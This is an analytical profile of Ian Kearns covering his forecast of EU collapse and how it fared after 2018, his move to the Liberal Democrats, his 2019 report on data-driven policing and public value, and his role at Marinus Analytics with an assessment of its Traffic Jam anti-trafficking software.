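Kearns thought the markets would never allow it. Anyone with savings in the country would expect the new currency to be worth less than the euro and move their money abroad at once. Banks would lose deposits, and the government's borrowing costs would rise as its bonds fell in price. The banks owned so many of these bonds that the fall would weaken them further. The euro countries had built their rescue funds for a country the size of Greece and could not save Italy or France. Investors would then ask which country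 was next.

He also expected trade to collapse, because of a payment system called TARGET2. When a Spanish company pays a German one, Spain's central bank takes euros from the buyer's bank, Germany's central bank credits the seller's bank, and the central banks record a debt. If Spain seemed likely to leave the euro, Kearns argued, nobody would trust it to honour those debts, and sellers would demand payment in hard currency, which Spain would soon run out of. This is the weakest step in his argument, because the German company has its euros as soon as the payment goes through, and the central banks carry the risk. Trade would suffer badly if the ECB cut Spain off, or if sellers who gave credit feared being paid later in a devalued currency, but the debts between central banks would not stop trade by themselves.

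The economic damage would then spread to politics. Kearns expected a deep recession, new trade barriers and an end to the single market. People from the worst-hit countries would look for work elsewhere, and politicians in the countries they moved to would blame them. Voters would turn to strongmen because the collapse would have discredited the EU's leaders and their liberal ideas.

Kearns thought NATO would collapse too, because politicians who had spent months blaming their neighbours for economic ruin could not then ask voters to go to war for them. Europe would return to a balance of power among rival states, without the arms control agreements that had helped to prevent open war during the Cold War. Only Germany could keep Russia from dominating eastern Europe, but it would need nuclear weapons to do so, and he did not expect it to build them. He thought war would then be a real possibility.

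All this depends on what he called the key assumption of the book, that governments could not manage a break-up of the euro.

### His remedies

Kearns wanted the EU to complete the banking union and set up a European Monetary Fund that would lend to governments in trouble without imposing rigid austerity. He also proposed stronger external borders, much more aid to Africa, a crackdown on tax evasion and corruption, and continued sanctions on Russia. He wanted to drop plans for a fiscal union and leave taxing and spending to national governments.

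Kearns told the Henry Jackson Society that he did not believe in his own recommendations, in the sense that he could not see leaders capable of carrying them out.

### A warning or a prediction?

Kearns said that the book's first sentence calls it a warning, not a prediction. The European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, repeated the distinction in its advertisement for an event with him, also titled *Collapse*. But when an audience member at the Henry Jackson Society asked him for odds, he put the chance of the EU collapsing within ten years at about 75 per cent. He gave The American Interest the same figure for the euro.

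Kearns was making a forecast as well as a warning, and the two need different evidence. The six scenarios show at most that a collapse was possible. To support the figure of 75 per cent, he would have had to estimate how likely each trigger was and how often it would cause a collapse, and he gave no such estimates in the talk. Law & Liberty's *Is the European Union Doomed?* described him as warning of the "overwhelming likelihood" of a break-up, while Oliver thought he mainly wanted to provoke debate and action, and both readings are fair because Kearns said both things.

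### The reviews

Oliver liked the book and Bruce Newsome, a Brexit supporter who lectured at the University of San Diego, despised it, but both complained about its thin references. In *Inside Remain's dissonant and dishonest echo-chamber*, Newsome (2018) singled out Kearns's statement that UN studies had shown migration does not make terrorism more likely, for which Kearns cited no study. Kearns admitted that the book was not academic, which excuses a short bibliography, but he still should have cited the studies so that readers could check the claim.

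Oliver also thought Kearns could have used academic work on how unions break up to decide which of the hundred or more possible triggers mattered most. Kearns answered in the talk that "you just have to stop somewhere when you're writing a book". That explains why he limited himself to six triggers, but not how he decided which ones to include.

The American Interest found much of the argument convincing but objected that Kearns supported President Macron's plans for much closer integration, which few member states wanted. This was largely a misreading. Kearns admired Macron for saying openly that the EU might not survive, but he called the campaign for a fiscal union counter-productive because it showed the markets how little solidarity there was. It was harder to answer Newsome's objection that the euro's basic flaw was a shared currency without a shared budget, and that Kearns proposed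 to leave budgets with the governments that had broken the rules before. Kearns recognised this flaw but thought voters would reject a shared budget, so he proposed remedies that might not prevent the crisis he feared.

Newsome was less fair elsewhere. He wrote that Kearns blamed only the ECB's former president for the euro crisis, shortly after quoting a passage in which Kearns blamed nearly all of the euro area's policymaking elite. He also mocked the argument that NATO would fall with the EU because they had almost the same European members, comparing it to saying that one supermarket's bankruptcy would ruin its competitors. But the EU and NATO don't compete for customers, and Kearns had given a better reason in his talk, which was that both depend on their members' willingness to make sacrifices for one another.

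A reviewer for Law & Liberty, an American website, doubted that the EU was in mortal danger. The reviewer saw no sign that Trump meant to abandon Europe's defence, expected tariffs between the United States and the EU to fall, and thought a shared wish to curb migration might unite Europeans. Kearns had already said that if every ally had promised to spend 2 per cent of national income on defence, Trump would have asked for 4. In 2025 Trump got NATO's members to accept a target of 5 per cent and put a 15 per cent tariff on most EU goods. The reviewer was more accurate about migration, since the EU agreed a stricter common asylum system in 2024.

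### What has happened since 2018

The first trigger came within weeks of publication, when two populist parties, the Five Star Movement and the League, formed a government in Italy in June 2018. Italy's borrowing costs rose, but the government backed down in a budget dispute with the European Commission that December and fell the following year. Giorgia Meloni, who had once called for Italy to leave the euro, became prime minister in 2022 and kept the country in it.

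In February 2020 Turkey announced that it would no longer stop migrants from leaving for Europe, and thousands went to the Greek border. Greece kept them out by force and suspended asylum applications for a month, with money and political support from the EU. The EU's members stayed united, but they partly compromised the liberal values that Kearns wanted the EU to defend.

The pandemic then brought a deeper recession than the one after the 2008 financial crisis. Kearns had said that something as ordinary as a recession would tip the euro area back into crisis, and that German politicians would no longer support Angela Merkel if she made commitments to save the euro. Instead, the ECB bought government bonds on a huge scale, and Merkel and Macron together proposed that the EU borrow money and give it to the worst-hit countries. In July 2020 EU leaders agreed on a fund of €750 billion, more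 than half of it in grants, with Italy the largest recipient. There was a backlash, as Kearns had expected. Austria, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden forced cuts to the grants, and Hungary and Poland held up the EU's budget for several weeks, but the fund survived.

Spain has not broken up, and the euro area has had no banking crisis on the scale of 2008. No country has followed Britain out of the EU, while Croatia and Bulgaria have adopted the euro.

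The EU's survival so far is evidence against his forecast but does not refute it. If the risk were spread evenly, a 75 per cent chance of collapse over ten years would mean about 13 per cent a year, and the EU would have had a little less than a one in three chance of lasting from mid-2018 to December 2026. Someone who thought the ten-year risk was only 10 per cent would have put that chance at just over 90 per cent. Survival to that date was therefore roughly three times as likely under the lower forecast as under his. His ten years run until 2028, and France elects a new president in 2027.

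The events of 2020 count against him more heavily, because they tested his reasoning. He was right that a severe shock would overwhelm the existing rescue arrangements, but he wrongly thought governments would be unable to agree on anything better. He could reply that he had always said the EU would collapse "unless something fundamental happens", and that joint borrowing on this scale was fundamental. But joint borrowing was also a step towards the fiscal union he had advised the EU to drop.

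### From Labour to the Social Liberal Forum

Kearns left the Labour Party for the Liberal Democrats in June 2018, two months after the book came out. He gave Brexit as one reason in *I left Labour for the Lib Dems because Jeremy Corbyn isn't radical enough* (2018). He also attacked Labour's plan to spend £11.2 billion on students, most of them from better-off families, while leaving many welfare cuts in place, and complained that its manifesto had nothing on using new technology to improve public services, for example by personalising them with AI. In a speech to Yorkshire Liberal Democrats that autumn, he said that private conversations with Paddy Ashdown, co-chair of the IPPR Commission, had played an important part in his decision.

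His essay on the subject appeared in March 2019 in *Keynes and Kearns: Am I a Liberal?*, a pamphlet from the Social Liberal Forum, a centre-left think tank and pressure group with roots in the Liberal Democrats. The pamphlet pairs it with a 1925 essay in which the economist John Maynard Keynes asked whether he belonged in the Liberal Party. Keynes thought free trade and temperance were no longer enough to sustain liberalism and proposed new concerns, including peace, women's rights and the economy. In *Am I a Liberal?*, a friendly review, Seth Thevoz called Kearns's essay the more personal of the two. Kearns had nothing good to say about conservatism but aimed most of his criticism at Labour.

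He became the forum's director on 9 June 2020. *Open letter from Ian Kearns* called the Covid-19 pandemic "not only predictable but predicted" and blamed a preference for efficiency over resilience, much as his 2008 working paper for the IPPR had. He wanted to turn the forum into a "think and do tank" that would train activists as well as publish ideas, and to campaign for electoral reform and the transfer of power from Whitehall to local communities. This plan was a more partisan version of the ELN's mix of research and advocacy.

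The main publication from his time there was *Citizens' Britain*, a collection of essays named after a 1989 book by Ashdown. It included proposals for a universal basic income and citizens' assemblies. Kearns was still director when he and Jon Alexander, a member of the forum's council, announced the collection's launch on 17 September 2021 in *Time to stand up for Liberal Democracy* on Lib Dem Voice. No source gives the date he left. In July 2026 two of the forum's officers, Hayes and Shreeve, were still arguing in *The Social Liberal Forum, a strategy for relevant liberalism* that the forum needed a focused strategy to become relevant.

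## Data, AI and policing: his work since 2018

In the year he published *Collapse* and joined the Liberal Democrats, Kearns returned to the use of technology in public services, an interest from his years at EDS and the IPPR. He led a project on data for the Police Foundation, a think tank that works only on policing, and was a visiting fellow at the University of Bath's Institute for Policy Research. The institute, the consultancy Accenture and the telecoms company BT helped fund the project.

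Kearns and Rick Muir published the results in March 2019 in *Data-Driven Policing and Public Value* (Kearns and Muir, 2019), which set out what forces were doing with data and what the public got from it. Muir, the foundation's director, had also worked at the IPPR. Their funders, Accenture and BT, had an interest in the subject because both sell technology to public bodies. In one of the paper's success stories, detectives solved a string of burglaries because the same phone had connected to BT wifi routers in four neighbouring houses. But the money doesn't seem to have softened the recommendations, some of which would have cost suppliers business.

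### Measuring public value

Kearns and Muir used "data-driven policing" to mean collecting and analysing many kinds of digital data to guide decisions, improve processes and give officers better intelligence. They used "public value" to mean everything a force contributes to society. They adapted the "policing bottom line", a list by Mark Moore of Harvard, to divide this value into nine parts: less crime, better detection, less fear, less vulnerability, civility in public places, fair use of authority and force, public trust, good service, and efficient and fair spending. They worried that forces judging new systems only by their effect on crime would neglect relations with the public, which also bring in intelligence.

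They arranged 23 case studies under these nine headings. This sorts the evidence more than it measures it, because they gave no scores and did not weigh each system's benefits against its drawbacks. They included systems they expected to work where nobody had published results. They put the benefits in one chapter and the problems in the next.

The Chicago Police Department appears in both. In 2017 it began opening centres where analysts and officers combined camera footage, gunshot sensors and crime records to predict where violence would occur. Shootings in the district of Englewood fell by 67 per cent that year. Kearns and Muir acknowledged that this did not prove that the centres caused the fall. The year before had been Chicago's deadliest for two decades, so some fall was likely anyway, and in early 2018 shootings were down 28 per cent across the whole city, compared with 34 per cent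 in districts with a centre. In the next chapter they described Chicago's list of people likely to be involved in shootings. The RAND research institute found that people on the list were no less likely to be shot than before, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting.

### Durham and the Netherlands

Durham Constabulary's Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) was one of the first algorithms a British police force used in its daily work. It forecast whether someone under arrest was at low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Custody officers used the forecast to help decide whether to offer the person a programme dealing with the causes of their offending, in place of prosecution, but the final decision was the officer's.

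Researchers tested HART on everyone taken into custody in 2013, comparing its forecasts with what those people did over the next two years. It was right 62.8 per cent of the time. It identified only 52.7 per cent of the people who turned out to be high-risk, but the rate of the most serious error, rating a high-risk person as low-risk, was 2.4 per cent. The designers had made the tool cautious, so it overstated the risk from some harmless people. Kearns and Muir pointed out that nobody had recorded how often custody officers were right without HART, so nobody could tell whether it was an improvement. They expected it to become more accurate if it used data from other agencies, but this would also make the privacy problem worse.

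They were more enthusiastic about Burgernet, a Dutch scheme with 1.6 million volunteers. After a burglary or disappearance, a police control room sends a voice or text message to participants nearby. Anyone who has seen something calls a free number, the operator passes the information to officers on the street, and everyone who responded later learns how the case ended. Police sent between 1,700 and 2,000 alerts a month. About 10 per cent led directly to an arrest, and another 40 per cent helped the investigation. Some of those arrests would have happened anyway, but regardless of the figures, Burgernet has the advantage over HART that people choose to join it.

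### Bias, privacy and weak rules

Kearns and Muir thought police data was always biased, because it records what people report and where officers look rather than where crime happens. Their best example was a study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, who trained an algorithm from the predictive policing company PredPol on old drug-crime records from Oakland, California. The algorithm recommended targeting black neighbourhoods about twice as much as white ones, although health surveys suggested that drug use was roughly equal. More patrols would then produce more records from the same streets and strengthen the bias.

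On privacy, they noted that British cameras were reading 25 to 40 million number plates a day and that Parliament had never agreed to the national database that stored them. Police were also asking victims of sexual offences for the entire contents of their phones, and forces were trying out algorithms without any code of practice. Officers might trust a forecast too much, or accept it only when it matched their prejudices.

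Public support was low. In a Royal Society of Arts survey, 2 per cent of people wanted machines to make decisions in the justice system and 60 per cent were opposed. In another poll, 44 per cent were comfortable with AI that supported a human decision, and almost as many opposed any use of it.

Kearns and Muir made 11 recommendations. They wanted citizens' panels to study the subject in depth, and every force to have a privacy and ethics commission that would examine surveillance systems before officers used them. New regulations would open the software behind algorithmic decisions to independent checks, and ban any tool whose prediction about a particular person could not be explained. They did not think a prediction should be enough to start an investigation. Inspectors would check that forces complied. Kearns and Muir also made recommendations on training, security, accuracy and common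 data standards, and proposed banning forces from buying closed systems that could not easily share data with others. They thought British forces should copy Burgernet.

### Permission first

Shortly before the report came out, Kearns summed up the argument in *Data driven policing*, a post for the Police Foundation, writing that forces would be wise to "seek permission first, not forgiveness after".

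His reasoning was largely practical. British policing depends on consent, and officers solve crimes partly because people give them information. If a force brings in a surveillance system quietly and the public finds out later, people may stop regarding the force as legitimate and stop helping, so it would lose one source of information while gaining another. He and Gude had made a similar case for legitimacy in 2008. He complained in the Police Foundation's *Public being shut out of crucial debate on police use of technology* about "the absence of any formal mechanisms for including the public's voice".

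The mechanisms he proposed would not require permission, however. The commissions would examine new systems, help write the rules and receive annual reports, but he and Muir did not give them the power to refuse a system. They were modelled on Oakland's privacy commission, a nine-member body that advises the city council. A citizens' panel chosen to represent the whole public could also easily approve a system that watches a small group, since most residents may be happy with it if they don't belong to that group. Kearns might answer that a panel would at least hear the objections before the force had spent the money, which did not happen with number-plate cameras.

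### Foresight and his statements on AI

Kearns was by then also chief executive of the Oracle Partnership, which he ran until about 2020. The firm practised strategic foresight, studying possible futures in a structured way to inform present decisions, and advised global companies on political, technological and environmental change. According to Connect Speakers Bureau, it combined human expertise with AI tools, but the bureau's biography does not explain what the tools did or how accurate the forecasts were. He co-wrote a report, *Climate and Culture: Shocks Ahead?*, in December 2019, when regulators were pressing banks and insurers to assess their climate risks. The work was close to the subject of his doctorate, political risk.

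All that has come to light of another paper, "AI and the Disruption of World Politics", is its title.

Kearns made his most general remark about technology in August 2021, when he looked back on the ELN's first decade with Browne and Shetty. He said he was "very pleased" that the network had started a project on nuclear weapons and new technologies. He argued that technologies are "not value-neutral", because they embody aspirations, and that people should see them as a chance to do things differently as well as a threat. The IPPR Commission's reports had focused mostly on the threat from technology.

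Kearns's known views on AI are mainly about policing. No known source records his views on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), on AI in the command of nuclear weapons, or on the risk that AI could cause a catastrophe. Welcoming a project does not commit him to its conclusions, and the ELN's publications on these subjects and Browne's statements are not evidence of what he thinks.

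### Joining Marinus Analytics

In a passage of the 2019 report that is relevant to his next job, Kearns and Muir described American police using AI to find children and other trafficking victims in online sex adverts. They cited Marinus Analytics, a Pittsburgh company, in a footnote. Some of the evidence came from suppliers, including Thorn, a non-profit that makes a rival tool, which said its software cut investigation time by up to 65 per cent. In the chapter on risks, Kearns and Muir acknowledged that such tools had already raised privacy concerns.

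By September 2025 Kearns was working for Marinus Analytics. The company's *creating AI solutions for social impact* called him its UK and Europe director when he took part in a congress on trafficking in Madrid on 11 September. The Org lists business development and investor relations among his duties. The World Border Security Congress' *Marinus Analytics Showcases AI-Driven Border Security Innovation, Traffic Jam*, an undated notice that was online by August 2026, calls him chief strategy officer, which is probably his current post.

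His other positions are less certain. The Police Foundation's profile of him, still online in September 2026, lists him as a senior associate fellow and a member of the ELN's executive board, but its wording matches his biography in the 2019 report. The Org also lists the board seat, but without confirmation from the ELN, it is unclear whether he still holds it.

### How Traffic Jam works

Traffic Jam, Marinus's main product, began as an undergraduate thesis that the company's co-founder, Emily Kennedy, wrote at Carnegie Mellon University in 2010. The software first copies adverts, photographs and customers' reviews from public websites where people sell sex. Cara Jones, the company's chief executive, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that it covers more than 20 American sites and another 100 platforms in 60 countries, and has analysed over 1.3 billion records (Jones,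 2025, *Testimony of Cara Jones*).

The software then looks for connections between adverts, and can use facial recognition to find the same person in different cities. In one case it identified a kidnapped woman, whose face was covered with tape, by a tattoo on her neck. Linked adverts give investigators a timeline of where someone has been and a network of people who may be under the same control. Marinus also compares the faces with police notices of missing people. Staff check the results, and investigators decide whether to act on them. If a case reaches court, the adverts can support a victim's testimony, so the case depends less on what she is able to say.

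The wording of an advert can also suggest trafficking. In The Star's *How a US startup is using AI to stop human trafficking*, Jones opened a website on her phone, picked an advert at random and found three warning signs. "New in the area" suggested that somebody had brought the woman to Pittsburgh, "Exotic Latina" suggested that foreign nationals were involved, and "24/7" suggested that she could not set her own hours.

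Jones told Congress that Marinus had checked 60,000 missing-person records in two years and found 734 victims aged 13 to 25 in sex adverts, or about one in 80. Finding even a few missing children this way would be valuable, but the figure combines children and adults, whom American law treats differently. A child sold for sex is a trafficking victim whatever the circumstances, while for an adult, prosecutors have to prove force, fraud or coercion. Jones did not say how many of the 734 were adults or how many the police had since reached.

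### The trial in Essex and Greater Manchester

The best independent check on Traffic Jam comes from Britain, where Essex Police and Greater Manchester Police worked with Marinus on a new version of the software. The Police STAR Fund, which supports experiments by local forces, paid for the work in 2024/25. More than 15 million adverts for sex had appeared in Britain in 2023, and the existing version showed them to officers in date order. The partners wanted officers to see the most worrying ones first.

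They asked trafficking survivors, charities and academics which features of an advert suggested danger. Marinus's engineers gave each feature a weight and wrote code to add up the weights. Suppose one woman's advert describes her as new in town and always available, and another's does not. An officer using the old version would see whichever advert was newer. In the new version, if those phrases were among the chosen features, the first woman's advert would move up the list, and the software would show any other adverts it could link to hers. The officer would then have to find out whether anyone was controlling her.

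Officers used the tool for eight months, with "modest" measurable results. It quickly found connections and built networks, but forces needed staff to turn these into usable intelligence, and many would be reluctant to pay for them. The evaluators also questioned the scores' risk factors and weights, noting that an advertiser might use a phrase simply because it attracts customers. Some officers felt obliged to follow up high scores they did not fully understand or believe. The evaluators suggested that future versions might drop risk as the main idea and list active local networks instead. The Office of Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *2024/2025 Police STAR Fund* also highlights this suggestion.

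Jones gave Congress a more favourable account in December 2025. She said the British tool, which Marinus calls STAR, revealed hidden networks, and suggested that similar automated risk scoring could help in the United States. The trial supports her claim about networks, but she did not mention the modest results or the doubts about scoring. Marinus is making the tool available to other British police users at no extra cost. There is no record of what Kearns did in the project, although it fell within the region he directed.

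### The objections

The Fuller Project reports in *AI is transforming the fight against trafficking* that many of the adverts in Traffic Jam's database come from people who sell sex by choice, and that software of this kind can struggle to tell them from victims. Olivia Snow, a dominatrix and research fellow at UCLA, objected that the technology always tracks the workers and never their clients. Traffic Jam does analyse what clients write, but mainly to learn about the people they pay, so she is largely right.

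Anjali Mazumder of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, thought the tools could be useful if investigators treated their output as a reason to look further, but she warned about bias. One model from 2016, trained on sex adverts, learned to treat the word "Asian" as a sign of trafficking. Jones's reading of "Exotic Latina" carries the same danger, even though a person made it. Researchers presenting a separate British checklist for such adverts to N8PRP, a policing research partnership, reported that officers found it effective but that it still produced false positives. They said it particularly needed to allow for migrant sex workers who work together. An algorithm may mistake several foreign women sharing a phone number for a trafficking ring.

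A false alarm can do harm even if it leads to no arrest. A study in Gwent, supported by the same police fund, found that sex workers there had little trust in the police. An unexpected visit from officers is unlikely to improve that trust. A Marinus manager told The Star that the company wants to make sure foreign officials don't use the software to target sex workers.

Sabra Boyd, a writer who survived trafficking, asked who gets to build these products and define safety for people like her. Marinus and the police consulted survivors in the British trial, but the published list of those consulted does not include sex workers who had never been trafficked, who are the people a mistake would harm.

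### Traffic Jam and his own tests

Traffic Jam does best on the test of human judgement. Kearns and Muir said that a prediction alone should not start an investigation, and both Marinus and the British forces have a person review the software's output before anyone acts on it. But some officers in the trial felt they had little choice when the score was high, which is close to the over-reliance Kearns and Muir had feared.

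The evidence is weaker on explanation. They wanted independent experts to be able to examine the code and officers to be able to explain a result in simple language. A list of weighted warning signs should be easier to explain than most AI, but Marinus does not appear to have published the list or the weights, and officers in the trial found the scores hard to understand.

The permission test is the hardest to pass. The published summaries of the trial mention no citizens' panel or ethics commission, and consulting experts about how to build a tool is different from asking the public whether the police should have it. Responsibility for asking lies mainly with the forces, where Kearns and Muir placed it, but Kearns now speaks for the seller. In the notice for the border congress, he told border agencies that Traffic Jam would help them disrupt criminal networks while keeping to "the highest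 standards of responsible use of AI". Marinus was proposing to identify possible victims before they travel and when they arrive, where a false alarm might lead to a migrant being refused entry. That is a new use of surveillance data, and by Kearns's own argument the public should have a say in it first.

He may be right about the product, but his commercial interest makes his assurances weaker evidence than the trial. The evaluators' suggestion would also bring Traffic Jam closer to the standards he set in 2019, because both police officers and defence lawyers can check whether two adverts share a phone number.
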